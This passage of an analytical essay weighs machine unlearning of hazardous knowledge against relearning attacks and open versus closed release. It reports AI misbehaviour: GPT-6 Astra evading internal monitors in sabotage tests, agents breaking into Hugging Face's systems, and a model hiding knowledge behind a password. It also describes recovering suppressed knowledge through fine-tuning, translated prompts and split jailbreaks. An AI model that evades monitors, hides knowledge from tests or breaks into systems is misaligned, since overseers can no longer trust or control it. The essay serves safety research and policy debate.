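McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps on either Wikitext, harmless biology papers, or a small part of WMDP's biology forget set. The models regained nearly all of their accuracy on biology questions. Wikitext alone was enough to return the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE held up best against fine-tuning on Wikitext, but failed when the training text was about biology.

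The RMU result is a little surprising, because Fan and colleagues had found methods like RMU fairly robust to training on unrelated tasks. The kind of unrelated text may matter a lot. McKinney and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods withstood fine-tuning, and that K-FADE is not an effective defence for open weights.

Adding the stored update to the fine-tuned models lowered their biology scores again, even for models trained directly on the forget set. K-FADE's update worked considerably better than those from RMU and ELM. McKinney and colleagues plot the scores after re-application but don't list them, and they write that the step "recovers some unlearning performance". This is encouraging but weaker than their claim that a provider can maintain unlearning cheaply. A provider whose tuned model still scored well above chance would have to run more unlearning or withhold the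 model.

K-FADE's update may transfer better because $G^{-1}$ keeps it away from changes that strongly affect the model's output on general text. Ordinary fine-tuning might mostly make those changes and so leave the update's effect intact. This is only a guess, and it would not explain why the update also works on models trained on the forget set.

The experiment covers one seven-billion-parameter model, and the relearning part measures only biology. McKinney and colleagues did not test a customer who expects the provider to re-apply unlearning and prepares for it. They also did not measure whether the tuned model could still do the customer's task after re-application, and a provider would struggle to sell fine-tuning if that step removed much of its benefit.

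### When re-application damages the customer's model

K-FADE's side effects suggest which customers would have trouble. The unlearned model produced gibberish when McKinney and colleagues asked it to explain how a virus enters a host cell, compare two DNA sequences, or summarise a finding about cells and a mutant peptide. A biology student might make harmless requests like these. The ELM model instead gave nonsense answers to questions about simple computer programs.

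These examples are not typical, because McKinney and colleagues chose them from the answers that unlearning had changed most. A firm that fine-tunes a model to draft tax letters would probably notice no difference. But the laboratory supplier's model might lose the ability to discuss the equipment it had just learned about, because many of the support conversations mention viruses and cell cultures.

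The provider could try to prevent this by adding the supplier's conversations to the retain set and computing a new update for that job. This would take more compute than adding a stored update. If the conversations overlap with the hazardous subject, protecting the model's performance on them would also protect some of the knowledge that the provider wants to suppress.

Providers could instead skip the unlearning for approved customers, as Li and colleagues propose, after "Know Your Customer" checks on who they are and what they intend to do. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI has given outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Shallow unlearning makes this fairly easy, since the provider still has the original weights and can decide for each job whether to add the update. A provider that trained its model on filtered data has no original version with the knowledge intact,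 although removable modules such as GRAM's might allow the same flexibility.

The provider could also leave the tuned weights alone and put the safeguard in front of them. *CURaTE* (2026) describes a system that stores an embedding, a list of numbers representing meaning, for each text to be forgotten. When a user sends a prompt $p$, the system compares it with every stored text $f_i$:

$$s_i = \cos\big(U(p),\,U(f_i)\big)$$

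$U$ is the program that produces the embeddings, and $s_i$ is close to 1 when the prompt and the stored text are similar in meaning. The system uses these scores to decide which response to return. Adding another text to the list takes effect immediately and doesn't damage the model's other knowledge, because the weights don't change.

*CURaTE* calls its method unlearning, but it works more like one of the provider's filters, since the model still has all the knowledge. That may be acceptable when the customer can never run the model without the filter. It doesn't completely solve the supplier's problem, though, because an honest question about growing a virus for a vaccine may look very similar to a text on the forget list.

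### When shallow unlearning is enough

The provider can re-apply unlearning after each fine-tuning job, so that the customer can only send prompts until the next job. Unlearning then only has to withstand prompting, and a method that merely suppresses knowledge may be able to do that.

This standard is much easier to meet than the one for open weights, but it has three conditions. The provider has to apply the update after every fine-tuning job, even those with harmless data, because they can also restore the knowledge. The update has to lower the score far enough on the tuned model as well as on the original. The provider also has to test the final model against jailbreaks, because a customer whose fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals will face fewer obstacles.

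When the provider's safeguards all work, making the unlearning more robust adds little. A customer who recovers the knowledge through fine-tuning loses access to it before sending a prompt. The provider also sees each attempt, so a customer who submits a hundred suspicious jobs will probably lose the account. Someone with downloaded weights can run the same attack a hundred times in private.

Robust removal is more useful when the provider can't rely on re-applying unlearning after fine-tuning, as with the laboratory supplier's model. If the hazardous part of virology had never been in the model, the provider could fine-tune it on the support conversations and serve it without that damaging last step. The model might know less virology than the supplier would like, but it could learn from the supplier's own material and would not have been trained to produce gibberish whenever a virus came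 up.

Robust unlearning also makes data screening more effective. To teach the subject to a model that never learned it, a customer would have to upload many documents that cover it. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, relearning biology took about seven times as much biology text after strict filtering as after RMU. A customer of a fine-tuning API has to send that text to the provider and pay for the training, whereas someone with open weights can train on it without anyone else seeing it.

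Finally, robust removal limits the harm from mistakes. A provider that handles thousands of fine-tuning jobs may eventually skip the update for one of them or use the wrong version. If the model had only suppressed the knowledge, the customer might then get access to all of it. The same mistake with a model that lacked the knowledge would matter only if the customer had uploaded enough material to teach it.

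Filtering is also not enough without unlearning when a determined customer gets enough hazardous text past the screening. Fine-tuning on that text can teach a filtered model the hazardous material, and only a step after training can remove it. A provider with a fine-tuning API therefore has good reason to use both methods for the most dangerous subjects.

### Fine-tuning on offer in 2026

OpenAI is ending the best-known service of this kind. On 7 May 2026, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired. Since 2 July, only organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to start new jobs. On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will also lose the ability to start new jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

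Neither this notice nor the one OpenAI added to *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) gives a reason for the decision. A customer who quoted the company's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. The notices contain no evidence that relearning attacks, or safety in general, influenced the decision.

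Customers already had few models to fine-tune. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for training on example answers and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, including their fine-tuned versions, on 23 October 2026. If the customer's account is complete, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would remain. OpenAI had announced no shutdown date for either by late July.

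These models are well behind OpenAI's newer ones. The company recommends GPT-5.6 models as replacements for many of the models it is retiring, and customers could not fine-tune the GPT-5 family through the self-serve platform. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses GPT-5 as its example of a model that outsiders can fine-tune, so some organisations may have been able to do so by private arrangement. For everyone else, a successful relearning attack through OpenAI's platform would have recovered only an older model's knowledge.

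Other companies can offer fine-tuning of the same models on their own terms. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, said that current customers could continue to train those two OpenAI models there. It also says that hundreds of customers have run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions. A developer that relies on re-applied unlearning has to trust each company that hosts the model to carry it out.

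Models that customers have already tuned will still need unlearning after new training jobs end. OpenAI will keep hosting these models after January 2027, and if it discovered that one had regained hazardous knowledge, it could still apply an update or take the model offline.

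## Unlearning when the weights are closed and no outsider can fine-tune

Outsiders who can only send prompts can't run a relearning attack, so they can recover knowledge left in the weights only if some prompt brings it out. Unlearning that fails under fine-tuning may therefore be good enough in this release mode. Researchers have to test this by attacking the unlearned model with prompts alone.

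### Tests that use only prompts

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (November 2024), Doshi and Stickland ran tests of this kind on two methods, LLMU and RMU, applying each to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained some models to forget WMDP's hazardous subjects and others to forget all of biology, with Wikipedia articles as the forget set. They chose training settings that brought accuracy on the target questions below 20% without ruining general ability.

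They then asked the questions again in different ways. In some tests, they put five solved questions from another subject, such as law or physics, before the real one. In others, they reworded the question, for instance by translating it or replacing technical terms with everyday words. For each model, they reported the kind of prompt that produced the highest score.

The unlearned models often replied with a stray character instead of choosing an option, so they could score below the 25% expected from guessing. Doshi and Stickland therefore also calculated accuracy on only the questions a model answered, shown in brackets in the table. They counted the unlearning as successful if no prompt reached 35% on this measure.

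| Model, method and subject | Original | After unlearning | With the best prompt | After fine-tuning on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, all biology | 69.6% | 11.7% (57.2%) | 39.6% (64.3%) | 71.3% |
| Llama, RMU, all biology | 69.6% | 13.6% (34.2%) | 37.6% (42.4%) | 69.5% |
| Llama, LLMU, WMDP biology | 71.0% | 3.0% (59.4%) | 37.4% (48.6%) | 72.7% |
| Llama, RMU, WMDP biology | 71.0% | 10.8% (29.6%) | None reached 35% | 72.0% |
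| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP biology | 66.3% | 14.6% (39.1%) | 27.4% (35.0%) | 65.7% |
| Llama, LLMU, WMDP cybersecurity | 46.6% | 1.0% (51.4%) | 17.8% (46.8%) | 47.1% |

Doshi and Stickland emphasise that a simple change of prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. The largest increase was on cybersecurity, where translating the questions into Farsi raised the Llama model's accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. Most of the increase came from the model answering more often, since the figures imply that it answered about 2% of the questions before translation and 38% after. The bracketed figures are better evidence of leftover knowledge, because when the model did answer, it was right about as often as the original model, although it may have answered only the easier questions.

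RMU held up better on WMDP. No prompt got useful answers out of the Llama model, and the Zephyr model's best score was close to chance. But fine-tuning on ordinary web text returned both models to roughly their original scores. Unlearning can therefore withstand customers' prompts and still be nearly worthless once someone can change the weights.

These tests were fairly mild because they used a fixed list of prompts, whereas an attacker can adapt each prompt to the last answer. Doshi and Stickland accept that better tests might succeed against RMU. Later results are mixed. Qi and colleagues recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge from TAR by using only the ordinary chat format, but jailbreak templates recovered little from BLADE. *RepSelect*, an unlearning paper from June 2026, counts recovery through either fine-tuning or worked examples in the prompt as a failure of robustness.

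All three sets of results come from small models. A frontier model may be better at understanding an unusual prompt, which could make its unlearning easier to get around.

### The safeguards a provider already has

A closed model would have other protections besides unlearning. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers on prompts and answers, verify some customers' identities, and monitor use.

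| Protection | What it stops | Cost to legitimate users | What removal adds if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Open requests for harmful help, and many jailbreaks | Refusals of some harmless requests | A jailbroken model has no hazardous knowledge to share |
| Classifiers | Prompts and answers that look like misuse, even when the model would comply | Blocked answers, or answers from a weaker model | A request that slips through gets a poor answer |
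| Account checks | People who can't show a legitimate need | Delay, or no access at all | A false identity doesn't help if every version lacks the knowledge |
| Monitoring | Misuse that continues over many requests | Less privacy, and interrupted work | The attacker learns less before the provider notices |

Refusals now rarely inconvenience ordinary users. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, refused at most 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, according to its *System Card* (2026). The model was also tested on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them through the API and to 99.53% on the Claude.ai website, where extra instructions make it more careful.

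Jailbreaks are harder to refuse than direct harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But an attacker can still keep trying jailbreaks until one works.

Classifiers catch some of what refusals miss. In Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter, a probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and sends anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 gives the public no more help with such requests than Opus 4.8 does.

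Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get past these filters, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they did get one by splitting the task into requests that looked harmless and using a weaker model to help. Removing hacking knowledge from Fable 5.1 might not have prevented this, because its answers were defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy allows.

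The filters also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic offers approved customers Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, so comparing the two gives a rare direct measure of this interference. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. Since the weights are identical, the gap must come from the safeguards or from chance.

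A provider can adjust a classifier much faster than it can retrain a frontier model. Fable 5 came out in June with biology filters that often fired on harmless questions. By September, Anthropic had revised them to fire 85% less often on harmless medical questions and elementary biology, although they still send life science research questions to other models. A developer who had removed too much biology from the weights would have to train the subject back in or return to an earlier version.

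Monitoring reduces privacy and may disrupt legitimate work. At launch, Anthropic kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester. Anthropic has since developed a system that lets large customers store this data themselves. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky, and warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

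Removal avoids these interruptions, but everyone who uses that version of the model loses the subject, including vaccine researchers. In return, it offers protection when the other safeguards fail together. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the events that a prompt gets past the refusal training, the classifiers and the unlearning. The chance that hazardous knowledge comes out is

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)$$

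If unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge, the last factor may be large, because a prompt strange enough to get past the first two safeguards may also get past the third. Translation, which got some LLMU models to answer again, might also make a classifier fail. If unlearning has removed the knowledge, the last factor should stay small for any prompt that doesn't supply the missing facts.

### Roger's argument for removing information

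Researchers had been judging unlearning partly by whether known jailbreaks failed. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Fabien Roger points out that somebody may later find a new jailbreak and extract information that the developer believed was gone. This can't happen if the weights no longer contain the information.

In this argument, relearning measures what knowledge is left in the model, so it doesn't matter whether customers could fine-tune the model themselves. Roger expects this test to work fairly well even on a model that deliberately hides that knowledge.

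Roger is also worried about what a model might do on its own. A model that turned against its developer would find it hard to threaten people with a biological weapon if it knew no biology, and hard to plan around the company's defences if it knew nothing about the company. Roger thinks a model could not easily rediscover such facts. He would also remove known types of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies, and descriptions of how an AI might gain power, except from models that work on defences against them. A model with enough time to think might rediscover a type of vulnerability, so he would also monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

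That monitoring may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. But OpenAI also found that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall, so it seems to need less monitoring.

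The danger Roger describes became real in 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Removing hacking knowledge could hardly have prevented this, since OpenAI was testing that knowledge. Training the model to behave better may help more. In a simulation OpenAI based on the incident, with production safeguards off, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

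Roger suggests filtering the pretraining data, finding a way to reverse memorisation, or training the model on false facts about the subject. If most of the vulnerabilities a model had learned were fake, it could not identify the ones that would work, and trying a fake one would probably get it caught. But honest users might also receive the false facts, and people could compile lists of them. Deeb and Roger tried a simple version of training on false facts, and it did not remove the true ones.

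He concedes that removal can't stop a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, since a student in a hacking competition and a criminal may need the same help. Removal also can't stop a model from learning facts that a user puts in the prompt, or from rediscovering them, and he expects this problem to grow as models improve. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that unlearning can't be a complete solution, especially for knowledge with both good and bad uses.

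A commenter on Roger's post suspected that the relearning test was too strict. Suppose a developer could cut every fact about Harry Potter out of a model. The model's remaining knowledge might still constrain the missing facts so closely that a little training on some of them would let it recover the others. The reply was that this would be little comfort, because an attacker, or the model itself, might also work out the missing facts. This is a reasonable answer for a safety test, though a failed test doesn't always prove that the original facts are still stored.

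Another objection was that deciding who has legitimate intentions is a job for security and authentication. The reply was that a provider can almost never tell from an account whether a customer is a student or a professional hacker, and that employees might misuse a model too. Companies now run verification programmes for their most capable models, which solve part of this problem, but only for the customers who go through them.

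The discussion also raised a problem with the relearning test. If a developer found a way to make models resist fine-tuning, a model might keep the hazardous knowledge and reveal it only to someone who typed a secret password. A relearning attack would recover nothing, and testers would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. The test is therefore more convincing for methods that delete information than for methods designed to make fine-tuning fail.

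Roger's case seems strongest for subjects that few customers need and a model could not easily reconstruct, such as parts of virology. It is weaker for cybersecurity, where the exceptions he allows would cover much of the work customers pay for.

### Stolen weights and insiders

If someone steals the weights, unlearning has to meet the same standard as it would for an open release. The risk of theft is the main reason for a provider to want robust removal in a model that outsiders can only prompt.

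Robust unlearning will not help if a thief can take a copy of the weights from before the unlearning. A provider that applies unlearning after training usually still has the original weights, and may need them to serve approved customers, as in Li and colleagues' proposal. Those weights would be the obvious target, so the provider would have to delete them or guard them more closely than the version it serves to the public. If the developer instead filtered the subject out of the pretraining data, no copy of that model contains the knowledge.

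An insider may be able to misuse a model without stealing anything. Anthropic mentions that a "helpful-only" version of its model, which has no safeguards, exists during training. An employee with access to such a version could ask it questions, and one with access to the training systems might be able to fine-tune it. Unlearning protects against these insiders only if the developer also applies it to the internal versions, which would make it harder for the company's own researchers to measure how dangerous the model could be.

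Public evidence gives little basis for judging how likely any of this is. OpenAI says the measures it took to secure Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, but OpenAI's servers still have to use the weights to run the model. OpenAI cites no outside test of these measures.

Outside accounts are less reassuring. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that independent researchers found flaws through which they could read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have let them see internal code and users' chat logs. The researchers said the company at first disregarded their warnings. These findings make it harder to assume that nobody could reach the weights, though they don't amount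 to access to the weights, which a company may protect much better than its messages.

In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio using a device hidden in a conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that the charge concerns illegal recording and doesn't allege theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign state, and that the employee's lawyer called the alleged conduct out of character. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already warned their staff about attempts to obtain company secrets. Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. A hidden microphone can't copy weights, so the case is better evidence of the motive to obtain secrets than of the chance of losing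 a model.

As with an open release, the benefit of robust removal would last only until another model with the same knowledge became available. But the stolen model might be the most capable in the world at the time, and the provider might not know that anyone had taken it.

Competitors can also copy part of a closed model by distilling its answers into their own model. Anthropic describes distillation on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the resulting models may lack adequate safeguards. Suppression may be enough here because, as in the UNDO experiments, the new model should not learn knowledge that never appears in the closed model's answers.

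### Different knowledge for different customers

Providers already sell different levels of access to one model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same way in June, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the next pair also works this way. Organisations apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In the life sciences programme, an approved laboratory gets biology safeguards suited to professional research, while the other safeguards stay in place. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so legitimate laboratories elsewhere had to wait.

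OpenAI also gave some users more access to GPT-6 Astra than others. In September, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026), which attended the company's briefing, reported that the testers were a handful of partners. OpenAI contrasts Daybreak Blue access with Astra's "default production configuration", which suggests that Daybreak Blue users and default users get the same weights with different safeguards.

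If knowledge were removable, a provider could serve different weights to different users. With GRAM, it could leave the virology module off for the public and switch it on for an approved laboratory. A single training run with $N$ modules produces $2^N$ possible versions, so Anthropic could configure its four-subject model in 16 ways.

A jailbreak that gets past all of Fable 5.1's safeguards reaches the same knowledge that approved Mythos 5.1 customers use. With GRAM, it would reach only what the core had learned about virology. Modules could also limit the damage from a theft. A thief who copied Fable 5.1's weights would also have Mythos 5.1, whereas a provider using modules could keep the virology module on a few well-guarded machines, so that a thief who copied the public version would not get it.

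Safeguards can make finer distinctions than modules, however. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to search. The two tasks draw on much of the same knowledge, so switching off a module would probably weaken both. Anthropic did not allow the public to use Fable 5 for either task, but was able to allow the first in Fable 5.1 by adjusting the safeguards. With modules, a developer has to draw the boundary before pretraining, when it labels the data for each subject.

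Under either system, the provider will give the restricted knowledge to a criminal who gets approval or takes over an approved customer's account. But modules would limit what the criminal gets to the subjects switched on for that customer.

A provider could use modules for a few specialised subjects and classifiers for everything else. Cybersecurity would be the hardest subject to confine to a module because so much of it overlaps with ordinary programming.

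## Dropping unlearning or restricting access, and what each costs

Experiments with relearning attacks measure how much training brings unlearned knowledge back. They don't show who would do that training, what harm the result could cause, or what developers would have to give up to prevent it. By themselves, then, they don't justify dropping unlearning because a little training undoes it, or keeping outsiders away from the weights and from fine-tuning.

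### What each conclusion assumes

Both arguments start from a finding that is well supported for small models: a few hundred training examples can restore most of what common post-hoc methods seem to remove. To conclude that developers should drop unlearning, one also has to assume that:

1. the people the developer worries about can train the model;
2. nothing the developer does after that training would stop them;
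3. unlearning is worthless unless it stops even the most capable of them;
4. every other way of removing knowledge fails too; and
5. unlearning costs more than any protection it still gives.

The argument for restricting access needs a different set of assumptions:

1. the recovered knowledge would help someone do serious harm;
2. that person could not get equal help elsewhere;
3. restricting the weights and fine-tuning would actually keep the knowledge from them;
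4. no removal method works well enough to make open release acceptable; and
5. the harm avoided is greater than the cost of the restriction.

### The case for dropping unlearning

Outsiders who can only send prompts cannot train the model. In Doshi and Stickland's tests, no prompt got useful answers about WMDP biology from the Llama model unlearned with RMU, although fine-tuning fully restored its score. A provider that dropped RMU from a prompt-only model because of the fine-tuning result would give up a protection that withstood the only kind of attack its customers could try.

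The provider might still drop unlearning if refusals, classifiers and account checks already stop nearly every attempt at misuse, because unlearning would then add little protection. That would be true even if relearning attacks didn't exist.

With a fine-tuning API, the provider can also reapply unlearning after each customer's training. Only the developer of an open-weight model has no way to respond once the weights are released.

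Safeguards that experts can remove may still be worth having, because they deter opportunistic users who wouldn't go to the trouble. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies in a mathematical model that adds up their benefits and harms. Sophisticated adversaries in the model can strip the safeguards from open weights. In the baseline, whose numbers are illustrative, the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the AI model's value to defenders by 13%.

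Shallow unlearning on open weights might deter casual misuse in the same way, at least until somebody uploads a restored copy.

On present evidence, not all removal methods fail. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* substantially resisted it for 10,000 steps.

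Unlearning has drawbacks even when it takes little compute. Models sometimes reply in gibberish to harmless questions related to the removed subject, and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that combining several safety techniques can compound the loss of performance. False confidence may be a bigger problem. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* cites researchers and policymakers who present unlearning as a way to remove hazardous material from models, for example in a report for the AI Seoul Summit. A developer that published a dangerous model's weights because it trusted shallow unlearning would do more harm than one that skipped unlearning and kept the weights closed.

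The argument is fairly strong when shallow unlearning is applied to open weights, and weak for the other release modes. Even with open weights, the main lesson is that shallow unlearning shouldn't count as a reason to publish the weights.

### The case for restricting access

Before most relearning experiments took place, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued for restricting some models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They expected some future models to be so dangerous that developers should not publish them, "at least not initially", because they could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They also argued that open release would help attackers more than defenders, and that developers could provide many of its benefits in other ways.

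The argument about attackers and defenders draws on earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe. Publishing helps defenders most when attackers would have got the information anyway, many people will work on a fix, and the fix is easy to make and distribute. This is often true of ordinary software, where a patch usually solves the whole problem and reaches users through automatic updates. With AI models, fixes are often partial, and a safety update may remove something the user wants to keep. If a developer found a gap in its unlearning, it could publish a better version of the model, but nobody who wanted the knowledge would switch to it.

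Seger and colleagues wrote that no method could reliably stop people from getting around an open model's safeguards. Relearning attacks support that claim for post-hoc unlearning, but they don't measure how much harm the recovered knowledge would do.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing marginal risk, the extra risk from open models compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search. An analyst should identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk and defences, and look for evidence that open models increase the risk. The analyst should also consider how defenders could adapt and state what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

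They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The cybersecurity judgement dates from February 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and is a poor guide to current models.

Closing the model helps only if the attacker also lacks an equally good substitute and the restriction keeps them out. Neither is certain, because open models trail closed ones by only months and a thief might copy the weights. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, since safeguards on an API can fail too.

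Restriction also delays some groups more than others. In Commey's model, $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which group $i$ finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and $u_i$ is the capability the model would give that group. After $t$ years, publishing the model has raised the group's expected capability by

$$u_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

because $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. The baseline sets $\lambda$ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, with $u$ at 1.10 and 0.95. After one year, publication has added about 0.43 to the adversaries' capability and 0.47 to the defenders'. Withholding the model would therefore hold defenders back slightly more. But opportunistic attackers, who rarely find substitutes, would gain nearly the full value of the model from its release.

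Robust unlearning would change these results, because Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries gain as much from open weights with safeguards as from open weights without them. If the model really lacked the knowledge, $u$ would be smaller even for those adversaries, but also for any defenders who needed that knowledge.

### Removing the knowledge during pretraining

Both arguments depend on the assumption that developers have no removal method good enough for open release. A third response to relearning attacks is to look for such a method by removing knowledge during pretraining, through data filtering or knowledge localisation. This slows relearning, but the model also loses some useful knowledge, and localisation takes some extra compute.

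It also depends on assumptions. The developer has to know before training which subject to remove, and be able to separate it from what customers need. It must be hard for attackers to collect enough training data to teach the model the subject again. The finished model must not be able to work out the missing facts or get everything it needs from documents in the prompt.

These assumptions are most plausible for specialised biology and much less so for cybersecurity, where attack and defence overlap. Removal during pretraining also doesn't affect open models that developers have already published.

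The planned release mode therefore matters before training begins. If a developer intends to publish the weights, it needs to remove the knowledge during pretraining, since post-hoc unlearning probably won't survive. If it plans to keep the model closed, it can leave the knowledge in and give approved customers access to it, but publishing the weights later would be riskier. Removing the knowledge is partly a way to keep open release possible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't undo the release.

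### What closing the weights costs

If developers stopped publishing weights, outside research would suffer first. Kapoor and colleagues explain that several kinds of work on safety, security and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) need access to the weights. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Most of the evidence about relearning also comes from open models such as Zephyr-7B and Llama 3. Outsiders could still experiment on old models, but they would find it harder to check a developer's claims about unlearning in a new one.

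Research on closed models is also hard to repeat, because providers regularly retire them. Providers' safeguards can also prevent some research. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would refuse to produce. Some research needs more than open weights. Researchers tracing the source of a model's biases, for example, also need its training data, which few developers release.

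Seger and colleagues suggest preserving some of this research by letting selected researchers download the weights, or by giving them deeper access through a special API. Downloaded weights could leak, and an API might not allow the fine-tuning a study needs. The developer would also decide who gets to examine its work, unless an independent body chose the researchers.

Restricting access also makes it harder to keep data private. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines and never send confidential records to the developer. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives this as a reason healthcare and finance firms may need local models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese model developer Z.AI co-wrote, says places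 without reliable internet access may need them too. These needs are real, although Z.AI has a commercial interest in open models.

Local control also lets people change how a model behaves. With a closed model, only the provider, which may be in another country, decides which answers are acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread that decision among many developers. Users can also adapt an open model to a language that large companies neglect, and keep a version that works for them.

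Closing the weights could weaken competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 cloud prices. A small firm that builds on such a model avoids that cost, and no supplier can cut it off for becoming a competitor. NTIA expects open weights to affect competition most among companies that build applications. But open weights do little to reduce the concentration of chips and computing power, and one very popular open model could itself become dominant.

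These benefits are hard to quantify. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models and relied on comparisons with open-source software, which is expected to contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, according to one econometric study. The comparison is imperfect because people can read and modify open-source software, while developers of open models often keep the training data and code secret.

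### Whether governments should restrict weights

After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out doing so in the future. It advised the US government not to impose restrictions "at this time", but to monitor the risks, including how quickly open models match closed ones.

The agency recognised that evidence of a danger might appear only after developers had built or released a model with the dangerous capability. If the model's weights were already public, developers could not withdraw it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that governments accept restriction as one of the strongest safeguards but still have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

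NTIA warned that a national restriction could send investment and talent to more permissive countries, and that the risk would persist if those countries kept publishing similar models. According to Commey, both the United States and China had policies supporting open-weight models at home as of July 2026, so a restriction shared by the two looks unlikely.

Narrow restrictions would have fewer downsides than broad ones. NTIA mentions a possible limit on models trained on biological data. But a crude threshold can miss dangerous models. The US definition used in NTIA's report covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, whereas people make fake sexual images with much smaller ones.

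### What ending fine-tuning costs

A provider that keeps its weights closed can reduce the risk further by no longer letting outsiders fine-tune the model, but customers then lose a way to adapt it. They can put instructions and examples in each prompt instead, which may work better as models improve at following instructions. Prompting is less helpful for a firm that needs a model to learn from thousands of old documents.

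Customers who have already paid for fine-tuning lose more. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on a tuned model would be wasted once OpenAI retired its base model. Another complained that the remaining products left no room to experiment with machine learning. These posts show what kinds of loss to expect, though two posts can't establish how common they are.

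Some customers may move to open models, which they can fine-tune more freely and sometimes more cheaply. Commey reports Meta's claim that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own infrastructure for about half the cost of GPT-4o. Meta was promoting its own model, and both models are now old. It is unclear how many customers would move.

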